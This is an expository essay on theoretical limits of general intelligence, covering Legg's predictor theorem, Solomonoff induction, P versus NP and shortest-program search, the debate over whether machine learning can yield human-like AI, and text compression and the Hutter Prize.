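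However, this weighting heavily favors simple environments. An environment of complexity 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one of complexity 20. If the shortest program that simulates an office is a million bits long, the office has a weight of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and an agent could be useless there without visibly lowering its score. The highest possible score still depends at least slightly on every environment, but only AIXI and its equivalents achieve it. An agent that people can build might get a high $\Upsilon$ just by being very good in a few very simple worlds.

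Goertzel proposes variants that deal with some of this. One lets the user give more weight to the goals and environments that matter. Another divides the reward by the computing resources the agent used. He also defines the breadth of an agent's abilities separately, and considers it largely independent of how well the agent does overall. These variants are closer to what people mean by general intelligence in practice, but each needs someone to specify which goals and environments matter, and the definition is no longer short once it includes that list.

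### The no-free-lunch objection

The no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory seem to rule out any general-purpose learner. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, a learner sees the correct labels of some items and must guess the rest. If every way of labelling the items is equally likely, all learners have the same expected error on the unseen items, which is 50% with two labels and 90% with ten.

Suppose there are two unseen items, each labelled 0 or 1. There are four ways to label them, and by assumption all four are equally likely given the labels already seen. A learner that guesses 1 for both makes two mistakes in one case, one mistake in two cases and none in the last, so it averages one mistake in two guesses. Any other pair of guesses gives the same average.

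The reply is that there is no reason to treat all labellings as equally likely. Doing so amounts to assuming that the world is noise, because fewer than one in a thousand of the possible ways to label a long list with 0s and 1s has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list of labels. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. They replace the equal weights with Solomonoff's and prove that some learner then does better than chance.

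They call this first result "extremely weak". It is weak because the learner in the proof gets its whole advantage from one very simple labelling, in which every item is labelled 1. The learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of items. If every label it has seen is 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. Otherwise, it always gives the same answer.

A second, more useful result concerns a learner that picks the simplest labelling that fits the examples. If the correct rule has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the learner sees a million examples chosen at random from a much larger, easily described collection, it mislabels at most about 0.2% of the rest, apart from some small constants. This result relies on the examples being random. Suppose the sixteen binary strings from 0000 to 1111 are each labelled with their first digit. A learner given only the first eight sees only the label 0, guesses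 0 for the rest, and gets them all wrong. Such a learner is also incomputable, because finding the simplest labelling means finding a shortest program.

The reply refutes the claim that a general learner is impossible in principle. The learner still depends on assumptions, however, and Lattimore and Hutter accept that a preference for simplicity is a bias. They call this bias universal because it favours no particular kind of structure.

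### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that no short program, even a slow one, can learn to predict every reasonably simple sequence.

He made the task as easy as he could. A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s and always answers with a guess at the next symbol. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however late. It may use unlimited time, memory and data.

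A trivial program that always guesses 0 learns some enormously complex sequences, such as a million coin tosses followed by 0s for ever. A slightly cleverer program learns any sequence that repeats. At first sight, then, a moderately clever program might learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity.

Legg's argument starts with any predictor $p$ and builds a sequence that $p$ always gets wrong:

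1. Ask $p$ for its first guess, before it has seen anything, and write down the opposite symbol.
2. Show $p$ that symbol, ask for its next guess, and write down the opposite again.
3. Continue in the same way for ever.

Suppose $p$ guesses 0 at first and after that always repeats the previous symbol. The construction writes 1. Then $p$ guesses 1, so the construction writes 0. Then $p$ guesses 0, so the construction writes 1. The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence, and $p$ gets every symbol wrong. A predictor that could detect alternation would predict this sequence correctly but fail on another. Guessing with probabilities does not help, because the construction can write whichever symbol $p$ rates less likely, and $p$ then does no better than a coin toss.

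The program that writes the sequence consists of $p$ and a short instruction to flip its answers. So the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor:

$$K(\text{sequence})\le K(p)+c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Now suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It cannot learn this one, so this one must have a complexity greater than $n$. It follows that $K(p)$ is greater than $n-c$. A predictor that learns everything up to complexity $n$ must itself have a complexity of about $n$ or more.

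A predictor of roughly that size exists. It stores the number $h$ of programs of length $n$ or less that keep writing symbols forever. To predict the next symbol in a sequence, it runs all programs of length $n$ or less in parallel until $h$ of them have reached that position, then copies the symbol from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Storing $h$ takes about $n$ bits, which is nearly all of the predictor's complexity. The extra length is therefore information about which programs keep writing, and the predictor could not have learned this from the sequence.

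Legg extends the conclusion to agents. An agent that maximises reward has to predict which actions will bring reward, so a very powerful computable agent must also be complex. AIXI has a one-line formula only because it does not have to be computable.

### What mathematics cannot certify

The theorem also implies that, for large enough $n$, no one can prove that any particular program learns every sequence up to complexity $n$, even though such programs exist. Legg modelled his proof on one by Gregory Chaitin, who had used program length to explain Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel had shown that any consistent and sufficiently rich system of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable.

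Suppose we fix a system of axioms and a number $n$, and we write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, looking for one that ends with "program $p$ learns every sequence up to complexity $n$". If it finds such a proof, it outputs $p$ and stops. This search program needs only the axioms, a routine for listing proofs, and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. If the search succeeded, the search program would be a description of $p$ with a length of about $\log_2 n$ plus a constant. But $p$ must have a complexity of about $n$. For large $n$ these cannot both be true, so the search never succeeds and no such proof exists.

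Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, the limit is around $n = 1{,}000$ bits, the equivalent of only about 125 characters of text. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

The result rules out a particular kind of guarantee, but it doesn't stop anyone from building such a predictor. Engineers rarely have such guarantees. For example, DeepMind didn't need a proof that AlphaZero would beat Stockfish before running the match.

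### Which sequences cause the trouble

Legg's theorem covers every sequence up to a given complexity, including those whose short programs take an extremely long time to write each symbol. Legg showed that all the difficulty comes from these slow sequences. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, writes the $n$th symbol within $2^n$ steps. After seeing $n$ symbols, the predictor runs every program of length $n$ or less for $2^{n+1}$ steps, keeps those whose output matches the data, and predicts the next symbol given by the first program left on its list. Eventually the right program is on the list and every wrong one ahead of it has dropped out.

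In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replies to Legg by citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed no more than $10^{120}$ elementary operations in its history. Once $n$ passes 400, $2^n$ is larger than that, so no process in the universe could generate a sequence slow enough to escape the short predictor. If the laws of physics set such a limit, an elegant universal predictor does exist for our world.

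The predictor would also be useless in practice, because with 200 symbols of data, about 25 characters of text, it might have to run $2^{201}$ programs for $2^{201}$ steps each, which is more than Lloyd's total. Hibbard acknowledged this and left open whether a predictor efficient enough to run in the universe could learn every sequence the universe can generate.

Legg's construction suggests that no predictor could predict every sequence. Anyone with the resources to run a predictor can generate a sequence it always gets wrong by outputting the opposite of each prediction, which takes almost no extra computation. Legg noted that his theorem still holds for measures of complexity that count running time. But such a sequence exists only because someone built it to defeat that predictor, whereas the weather, for example, doesn't depend on what forecasters predict.

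Some things do respond to predictions, including opponents in markets and war. Hibbard studied this case as a game between a predictor and an "evader" that sees the predictor's guesses and tries not to match them. He proved that whichever side has enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents eventually wins every round. In small experiments, each side used a lookup table that grew when that side won and shrank when it lost, and one side usually ended up with all the resources. Making random choices more often prevented this, because a truly random player wins half the rounds against any opponent.

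So the theorem rules out a short, computable predictor that succeeds on every simple sequence. It does not rule out one that succeeds on the sequences people care about, which come from physics, living things and human culture, and mostly do not depend on what the predictor guesses. But predicting those sequences is a different problem, and it can't be fully stated in one line like "predict any sequence", because it depends on what our world is like.

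### Universal or computable

Defenders of the theory often treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal that real systems approach as they get more computing power. Sterkenburg argues that this ideal gives much less guidance than it seems to.

He starts from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used in 1963 to criticise Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. A universal method of prediction should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable, or nobody could use it. Putnam proved that no method meets both conditions. The flipping construction is enough to show this, because it produces, for any computable method, a computable sequence that defeats it.

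Solomonoff's approach, in the rigorous form that Leonid Levin gave it around 1970, can seem to avoid the problem by relaxing the second condition. The weights only have to be quantities that a computer can approach from below, through estimates that never fall. The mixture of all such weightings belongs to the same class, so the original argument no longer excludes it.

The trouble returns when one turns the weights into predictions. Suppose a computer could approximate the predictions from below as well. We could then construct a sequence that starts with a run of 1s. Since 111… is computable, the predictor must eventually give another 1 a probability above one half, and the computer would detect this in finite time from the rising estimates. We then add a 0, return to adding 1s, and repeat the process. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor is wrong about it infinitely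 often, which contradicts its universality. Solomonoff's predictions therefore fall outside the class that can be approximated from below, and Sterkenburg shows that the same conflict arises if the class is widened further.

In practice, anyone approximating Solomonoff induction has to stop the calculation at some point and act on the current estimate. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor and lacks the universality that distinguishes Solomonoff induction.

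A further problem is that the predictions depend on the choice of machine. In the six-program example, a different machine could swap the lengths of "01 repeated" and "0101, then 0 for ever", so that the second takes three bits and the first takes five. After 01010, the method would then give a probability of 80% to 0, where before it gave 80% to 1, even though the data are the same. Lattimore and Hutter expect such effects to fade with more than about a thousand items and a natural choice of machine. Sterkenburg answers that the theory does not define which machines are natural. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of machine and limit on computing, so the advice to approximate the ideal does not rule out any computable predictor.

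The dispute affects how people interpret neural networks. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who set a network's parameters at random and looked at which functions it computed. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, roughly in line with a weighting of $2^{-\text{complexity}}$. The study used a standard compression method as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Mingard and colleagues saw a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important, but describes it as a particular bias that matches a particular kind of compression. Whether the bias helps depends on the data the network has to learn.

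## Finding the shortest explanation quickly

No computer can run Solomonoff's method, because some programs never finish and no general procedure can pick them out. A time limit removes that obstacle. The problem is then to find a program of at most $k$ bits that outputs the given data within $T$ steps. Anyone can check a proposed program by running it for $T$ steps and comparing its output with the data. A computer could solve the problem by trying every program of up to $k$ bits, so the only difficulty left is how long that would take.

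A fast method for finding the shortest explanation might discover the patterns behind share prices or Shakespeare's plays without anyone teaching it about either, according to Aaronson's *The Limits of Quantum Computers* (2008). Other researchers have used complexity theory, the branch of mathematics Aaronson draws on, to argue that nobody can build a human-like machine by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

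### P, NP and 3-SAT

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size $n$, such as the number of digits in a number or corridors in a maze. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Sorting a list is in P. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard it is to find one. Sudoku, played on grids of any size, is in NP. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer.

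Some problems that seem to need an exhaustive search can be solved much faster. Aaronson gives the example of a matchmaker who has a list of a thousand men and women and knows who is willing to marry whom. There are far too many possible pairings to check one by one, but in 1965 Jack Edmonds found a polynomial-time method that pairs everyone off whenever this is possible. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved in polynomial time.

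The standard example of a problem with no known shortcut is 3-SAT. It starts with a logical formula such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d).

Each bracket is a clause with three items. The task is to set each letter to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true item. Setting all four letters to false works here, but setting only *a* to true fails because the second clause then has no true item. A formula with 1,000 letters has $2^{1000}$ possible settings, and no known method avoids a search that grows exponentially on every formula.

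The problem becomes easy when each clause has only two items (2-SAT). The clause "a or b" means that if *a* is false, *b* must be true, and a program can follow these forced steps from letter to letter. The formula has no solution only if, for some letter, making it true would force it to be false and making it false would force it to be true. In 3-SAT, ruling out one item still leaves a choice between two others, so the choices multiply.

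In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and, independently, Leonid Levin showed that some problems are NP-complete, the hardest in NP. 3-SAT is one of them. The proof represents the run of a program that checks solutions as a grid of bits, with one row for each step. Each bit depends on only a few bits in the row above, so short clauses can ensure that the grid follows the computer's rules. One more clause requires the program to end with "yes". The resulting formula has a solution exactly when the original problem has one, so a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

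### From formulas to programs

The same construction works for the shortest program. Let $k$ letters stand for the bits of the unknown program, and let many more stand for the contents of the computer's memory at each of the $T$ steps. Some clauses force each step to follow from the one before, and others force the output to match the data. In any solution, the $k$ letters give a program that produces the data within $T$ steps. To find the shortest such program, start with a small $k$ and raise it until a solution appears. A longer time limit makes the formula larger, since describing a trillion steps takes at least a trillion letters.

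Suppose $k$ is 100, about as much information as a dozen typed characters. There are $2^{100}$ programs of that length, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, and a computer that tested a billion of them a second would take about 40 trillion years. If the formula were a million symbols long, a 3-SAT method that took $n^2$ steps would finish in about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. Adding ten bits to $k$ would make the exhaustive search take 1,024 times as long but would hardly affect the 3-SAT method.

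A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore find shortest programs quickly, but it isn't clear that the reverse holds. A closely related problem is to find the smallest circuit, or network of logic gates, that computes a given table of 0s and 1s. *Learning with distributional inverters* (2021) lists as a major open question whether this problem is as hard as the NP-complete problems. Finding the shortest explanation could in principle be easy even if P and NP differ.

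Cryptographers have to hope that there is no fast way to find a short program that produces a given string. They rely on pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. The generator and the seed together give a short description of the string, so a fast method for finding short programs would show that the string isn't random. Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that nobody has proved that these generators exist, but there are many plausible candidates.

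### Aaronson's argument

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked whether a machine could find a proof of $n$ symbols in a number of steps that grew only like $n$ or $n^2$. He thought such a machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. Aaronson extends the idea to subjects in which nobody can specify what counts as a right answer. One could ask a fast NP solver for the neural-network settings that best predict past share prices, or for the shortest program that outputs the complete works of Shakespeare within, say, 100 million operations.

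In an earlier version, from 2005, Aaronson discussed the smallest circuits that output market data, the human genome or Shakespeare's works. He suggested that people might study these circuits to get rich on Wall Street, retrace evolution or generate a new play. His reasoning was that people can broadly understand what they can compress, and predict what they can understand.

"Write a good play" is not in NP, because no program can check whether a play is good. The argument instead uses the problem of finding the shortest program that reproduces Shakespeare's existing plays, since another program can easily check whether it reproduces them. If the shortest program does so by capturing how Shakespeare wrote, it might be able to write new plays.

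Cook and Levin's theorem appeals to defenders of simply defined problems because it provides a proven translation from one problem to thousands of others, which the label "AI-complete" lacks. The solver itself need not be intelligent, because it would only satisfy logical formulas, and any understanding would be in the programs it found. This therefore supports the transfer claim more than the requirement claim.

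Theorists have proved parts of the link between compression and learning. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys results in which a fast procedure for telling structured data from random data is enough to construct a learning algorithm. This is surprising, because recognising that a short description exists seems much easier than finding one.

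### What a short program is worth

A short program that fits the data often does predict well, and simple counting shows why. Suppose each case has a yes-or-no answer, and a program of at most 100 bits gives the right answer in 10,000 cases chosen at random. A program that is wrong about more than 1% of all cases would pass this test with a probability of at most $0.99^{10000}$. There are about $2^{101}$ programs of 100 bits or fewer, so the probability that any bad one passes is at most

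$$2^{101}\times0.99^{10000}\approx6\times10^{-14}.$$

The calculation requires only that the program be short compared with the data, not that it be the shortest. If a 60-bit program exists and a learner finds a 100-bit one, the bound still holds. Good prediction may therefore be possible without finding the shortest program, which is what makes the problem so hard.

Predicting from the shortest explanation also requires future cases to come from the same source as past ones, and future share prices may not. Aaronson says that the settings that best fit past prices aren't guaranteed to fit future ones. He calls them "a decent bet", provided that nobody else knows them. Once several traders use the same program, their trades change the prices it was supposed to predict.

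He also cautions that the shortest program that outputs Shakespeare's works might do so "in a boring way", by an improved form of text compression. A fast solver would find something like a simulation of Shakespeare's brain only if that gave a shorter program.

It almost certainly would not. Ordinary compression software reduces the complete works to something over a million bytes, or about 10 million bits. The human genome, at two bits for each of its three billion letters, takes about 6 billion bits, and it contains nothing about Shakespeare's education or London in the 1590s. The time limit is also too short. A brain has more than 80 billion neurons, so 100 million operations could not update each of them even once. Raising the limit far enough would make the 3-SAT formula too large to store. With much more data, including an account of how people think could make the program shorter,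 since the program needs to include that account only once, however much text it explains.

A program might predict well without explaining anything. Radboud University quotes a researcher who compares AI models of the mind to tide tables, which people used to predict high water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. A defender who wants general ability and not a scientific theory can accept this. But in his earlier version of the argument, Aaronson also promised understanding, which would require someone to be able to read the circuit.

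### Fast in theory

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson says that essentially all complexity theorists assume P and NP differ. He finds P = NP implausible because it would be as if anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Quantum computers are also unlikely to help, since no known quantum method solves NP-complete problems efficiently.

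A proof that P equals NP might also have no practical use. A method that takes $n^{10000}$ steps is polynomial, but even at $n=2$ the number of steps has more than 3,000 digits. A method that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps is exponential, but it takes only about 22,000 steps when $n$ is a billion. Aaronson, who gives these two formulas, adds that the polynomial methods found so far have usually been usable in practice and the exponential ones unusable. A polynomial method for 3-SAT might be an exception.

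Levin found a striking example of the gap between theory and practice. His universal search, published in 1973, solves any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and in one sense it is as fast as any possible method. It works like this:

1. Run all programs side by side, giving a program of length $\ell$ a share of about $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time.
2. Whenever a program outputs a candidate solution, check it.
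3. Stop when a candidate passes.

If a program of length $\ell$ can solve the problem and check the solution in $t$ steps, Levin's search finds a solution within about $2^{\ell}t$ steps, apart from a small factor. The multiplier $2^{\ell}$ does not depend on the size of the problem, so complexity theorists treat it as a constant. If P equals NP, Levin's search already finds solutions to satisfiable 3-SAT formulas in polynomial time, and nobody needs to discover the fast program first.

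The constant makes this useless. If the clever method is 100 bits long, the search is about $10^{30}$ times slower than the method itself. If it is a kilobyte long, which is still very short for useful software, the factor is about $10^{2408}$. Jürgen Schmidhuber's adaptive version of the search spends more of its time on the kinds of program that have worked before, which can shrink the constant enormously. But that speedup comes from what the system has already learned about its problems, and how well it can learn that is the original question.

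### A theorem against learning human behaviour

Complexity theory is also the basis for the most ambitious argument that learning cannot lead to general intelligence, made by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought may be a kind of computation, and so that a machine could have it in principle, but they claim to prove that machine learning cannot produce such a machine in a realistic amount of time.

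They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each consists of a situation and something a person might do in it, with no errors or irrelevant details. She may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program $A$, no longer than a given limit $K$, such that

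$$p_A\ge\frac{h}{b}+\epsilon(n).$$

Here $p_A$ is the program's score, the probability that it does something a person might do in a situation drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution that the examples come from. There are $b$ possible behaviours, of which $h$ would be human-like in any given situation, and $n$ is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the score of a machine that guesses at random. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of $n$. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her probability of success $\delta(n)$ meets the same condition.

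This is a very low bar. If 20 of the 1,000 possible behaviours in each situation were human-like, guessing would score 2%, and a program that scored 2.1% might pass.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The examples are pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit, and the solver can draw as many as it likes. It knows that either some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always gets $y$ right from $x$, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and it has to say which. This closely resembles the search for a short explanation, except that the solver only has to say whether one exists. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP.

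Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could then use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as the behaviour, and set $K$ equal to $k$.
2. Run the learning method and test the program it produces on new pairs.
3. Repeat many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

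When a perfect program exists, each run of the learning method has some chance of finding a program that beats guessing. If that chance is 1%, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. When no good program exists, the method can't find one. Running it repeatedly would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Experts believe no fast method can do this, even with random choices, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable.

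"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any system engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that claims that human-level AI is inevitable are false. It calls current systems "decoys", which look human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously. It extends this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because these too apply to an unlimited range of situations. It also argues that engineers could not use machine learning to produce the parts of a mind separately and then assemble them, because a fast way of doing that would also be a fast way of solving AI-by-Learning.

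### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, answered in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. His main objection is that $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program could generate examples from. The reduction gives the learning method pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not have anything to do with people. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on those pairs, and then the reduction produces no contradiction.

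The proof does work if the learning method must succeed on every such distribution, as the appendix to the original paper requires. But the problem then becomes the general one of learning any efficient rule from examples, rather than one about human-like AI. Theorists have believed since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that no fast method can solve this general problem.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to other tasks. The mathematics is not specific to people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and "prove" that no machine can learn to classify them. A neural network learned to do so in 2012. One could also "prove" that no machine can learn whether an image is brighter or darker than medium grey. This second example is more decisive. A defender of the theorem could object that ImageNet is a fixed collection,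 whereas the theorem concerns what happens as situations become ever more complex, but that objection doesn't apply to brightness, which remains easy to judge however large the images become.

Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. A record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess, and photographs have a layered structure of edges, shapes and objects. To prove that such data are unlearnable, one would first have to define human-like behaviour mathematically. Van Rooij has emphasised that the theorem covers only distributions whose examples an efficient program can generate. Guerzhoy replies that these still include countless distributions that no group of people would produce.

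A possible repair is to find human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, including ones that scramble information so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps. People usually do such calculations on paper, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps has an easier task. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a cipher, learning is impossible, but for an uninteresting reason. And if people only use algorithms that already exist as computer programs, a learner could find those programs in its training data.

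The remaining objection concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. No bias suits every distribution, but a bias can suit a particular one very well. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small pattern detector to every part of an image, which works well because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere. A learner might have a bias that suits human behaviour in the same way. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find such a bias, but the theorem does not rule one out. The theorem, as Neerlandistiek (2024) reports it from a lecture by van Rooij, is that learning a model of human thought is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification matters because engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design.

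These objections also undermine the claim that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's because she works under ideal conditions. Clean data and a low pass mark make her task easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with any distribution may make it much harder. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

Guerzhoy objects to the proof, and his objection seems right, but he doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem.

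Guerzhoy (2026) has since gone further in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, arguing that anyone who thinks the mind is physical should hesitate to assume that P and NP differ in this debate. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P does equal NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This argument is weaker than his first one, because there is a simpler explanation. Producing language users may be an easy case of a problem that is hard in general, as his own reply had suggested, and that would be compatible with P and NP being different.

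### Worst cases and actual data

If P and NP differ, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but particular instances can still be easy. Guerzhoy points out that formulas with two items in each clause are easy to solve, even though there is probably no fast method for logical formulas in general. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, because formulas that describe real circuits have structure that a solver can exploit.

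Complexity theory does have a practical bearing on the limits of AI. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, claims that it has none, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions to problems of ever-increasing size. But cryptographers need codes that are hard to break on typical messages, not only in the worst case. If those codes are sound, no learner of any design will predict the output of a good pseudorandom generator from examples in a feasible amount of time.

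The same assumption rules out a fast learner that finds every short explanation, since some short explanations are the seeds of such generators. Goldberg and colleagues accept that the most general learning problems are intractable if standard cryptographic conjectures hold, but they expect more restricted ones to be easier. Human language and behaviour are a restricted case. People did not design them to hide their patterns, and children learn much of both from examples. How much a machine can learn from the same kind of data depends on their structure, and researchers can find out only by studying the data or training a machine on them.

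## Predicting human text

The most common way to train a machine on human language is to have it predict the next symbol. Solomonoff induction applies to the same problem for every possible sequence, but no computer can run it. Restricting the problem to human text makes it practical, and some researchers think the restricted problem is still broad enough to require general intelligence.

### Prediction is compression

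If a predictor gave a symbol probability $p$, the usual score for that forecast is $-\log_2 p$, which is also the number of bits needed to store the symbol. A symbol with probability 1 takes no bits, one with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about ten.

Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, uses the example of a message made of ten a's, one b and an end marker. A predictor that considers the three symbols equally likely pays 1.58 bits for each, or 19.0 bits in total. One that gives 0.7 to a, 0.2 to b and 0.1 to the end marker pays

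$$10\times0.515+2.32+3.32\approx10.8\text{ bits}.$$

Arithmetic coding turns these code lengths into a file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the message's first symbol, divides that part in the same way for the next symbol, and so on. In the example, ten a's leave the interval from 0 to 0.0282. The b narrows it to between 0.0198 and 0.0254, and the end marker to between 0.02486 and 0.02542. Any number in that last interval identifies the whole message. The interval is $2^{-10.8}$ wide, so a binary fraction of about eleven digits will usually do, though here the nine-digit fraction 0.000001101 falls inside. The decompressor runs the same predictor, divides the interval in the same way, and reads off the symbols.

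A compressor can also serve as a predictor if we add each possible next symbol to the text in turn and measure how much longer the compressed file becomes. If an "e" adds one bit and an "x" adds ten, the compressor has in effect given "e" a probability of one half and "x" about one in a thousand. Fraser calls the coding half of compression solved, so any further gain has to come from better prediction.

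### Why text might require general intelligence

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney started a public ranking of text compressors in 2006. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, he argues that compressing text is "AI-hard", meaning that solving it would solve every other problem that consists of reading or writing language.

He begins with speech recognition. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound nearly the same, so a program can choose between them only by estimating which is more likely as English. It looks for the text $s$ that maximises $P(x\mid s)\,P(s)$, where $x$ is the sound. The first factor describes the acoustics, and the second is text prediction. Reading scanned pages and translating have the same structure.

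He then turns to the Turing test. Suppose a machine can calculate the probability $P(s)$ of any string that people might write, including whole conversations. When the judge asks a question $q$, the machine can give each answer $a$ with probability

$$P(a\mid q)=\frac{P(qa)}{P(q)},$$

and its answers will follow the same distribution as a person's. This assumes that the judge and the human contestant share one distribution. Mahoney argues that dropping the assumption only helps the machine, because a judge who expects people to differ will forgive more. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, had already worked out when the machine wins: it does so when the judge finds its answers less surprising, on average, than the human's. A machine can therefore pass by matching what the judge expects of people, even if real people are different.

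An obvious objection is that people use language well but compress it very badly. Mahoney replies that people do the hard part of compression, which is knowing that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod". They can't reproduce exactly the same probabilities twice, once to compress the text and once to decompress it, but a computer can do this easily.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang in March 2023. He described a long detective story with many characters and clues, in which the detective is about to name the criminal on the last page. Predicting that name well, he argued, requires having followed the plot. That month he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) well means understanding the reality that gave rise to it.

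Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, has funded the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia since 2006. The prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, makes the same argument using a passage about web documents with twelve words missing. Matching repeated phrases is enough to fill some of the gaps. Others require grammar, one requires counting the items in a list, and a few require some knowledge of markup languages.

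These examples show that understanding helps prediction, but how much it helps also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the detective story has ten equally plausible suspects. A predictor that hasn't followed the plot needs $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, for the murderer's name. At 0.9 bits per character, a novel of 500,000 characters takes 450,000 bits, so identifying the murderer improves the score by less than one part in 100,000. Following the plot also helps with dialogue and later events, but spelling, grammar and stock phrases make up much more of the score. A system can therefore come very close to the best possible score without being able to identify the murderer.

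Predicting human text perfectly would take more than human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that some web pages list codes called hashes, each followed by the text it was computed from. Whoever made the page started with the text, but a predictor sees the hash first and would have to work out the text from it. Cryptographers designed hashes to make this infeasible. The practical question is therefore what a system gains by predicting text well but imperfectly.

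### The Hutter Prize

Contestants for the Hutter Prize must compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as of 3 March 2006, and reproduce it exactly. Until 2020 they used only the first 100 million bytes. The size of the program counts towards the total, because otherwise a contestant could hide the whole file inside the decompressor. Every 1% improvement on the record earns 1% of a nominal €500,000. The rules limit memory to 10 gigabytes and running time to about 50 hours on the organisers' test machine, and they forbid graphics processors, the chips on which most neural networks run.

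The latest award listed on the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* went to Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in 2024. Their total was 110,793,128 bytes, so the score is

$$\frac{110{,}793{,}128\times 8}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx0.886\text{ bits per character},$$

if each byte counts as one character, which is nearly true of English text. The baseline from 2019 was 0.933. Programmers are still building on the 2024 winner, for instance in a submission called *cmix-obias*, so the record may not last.

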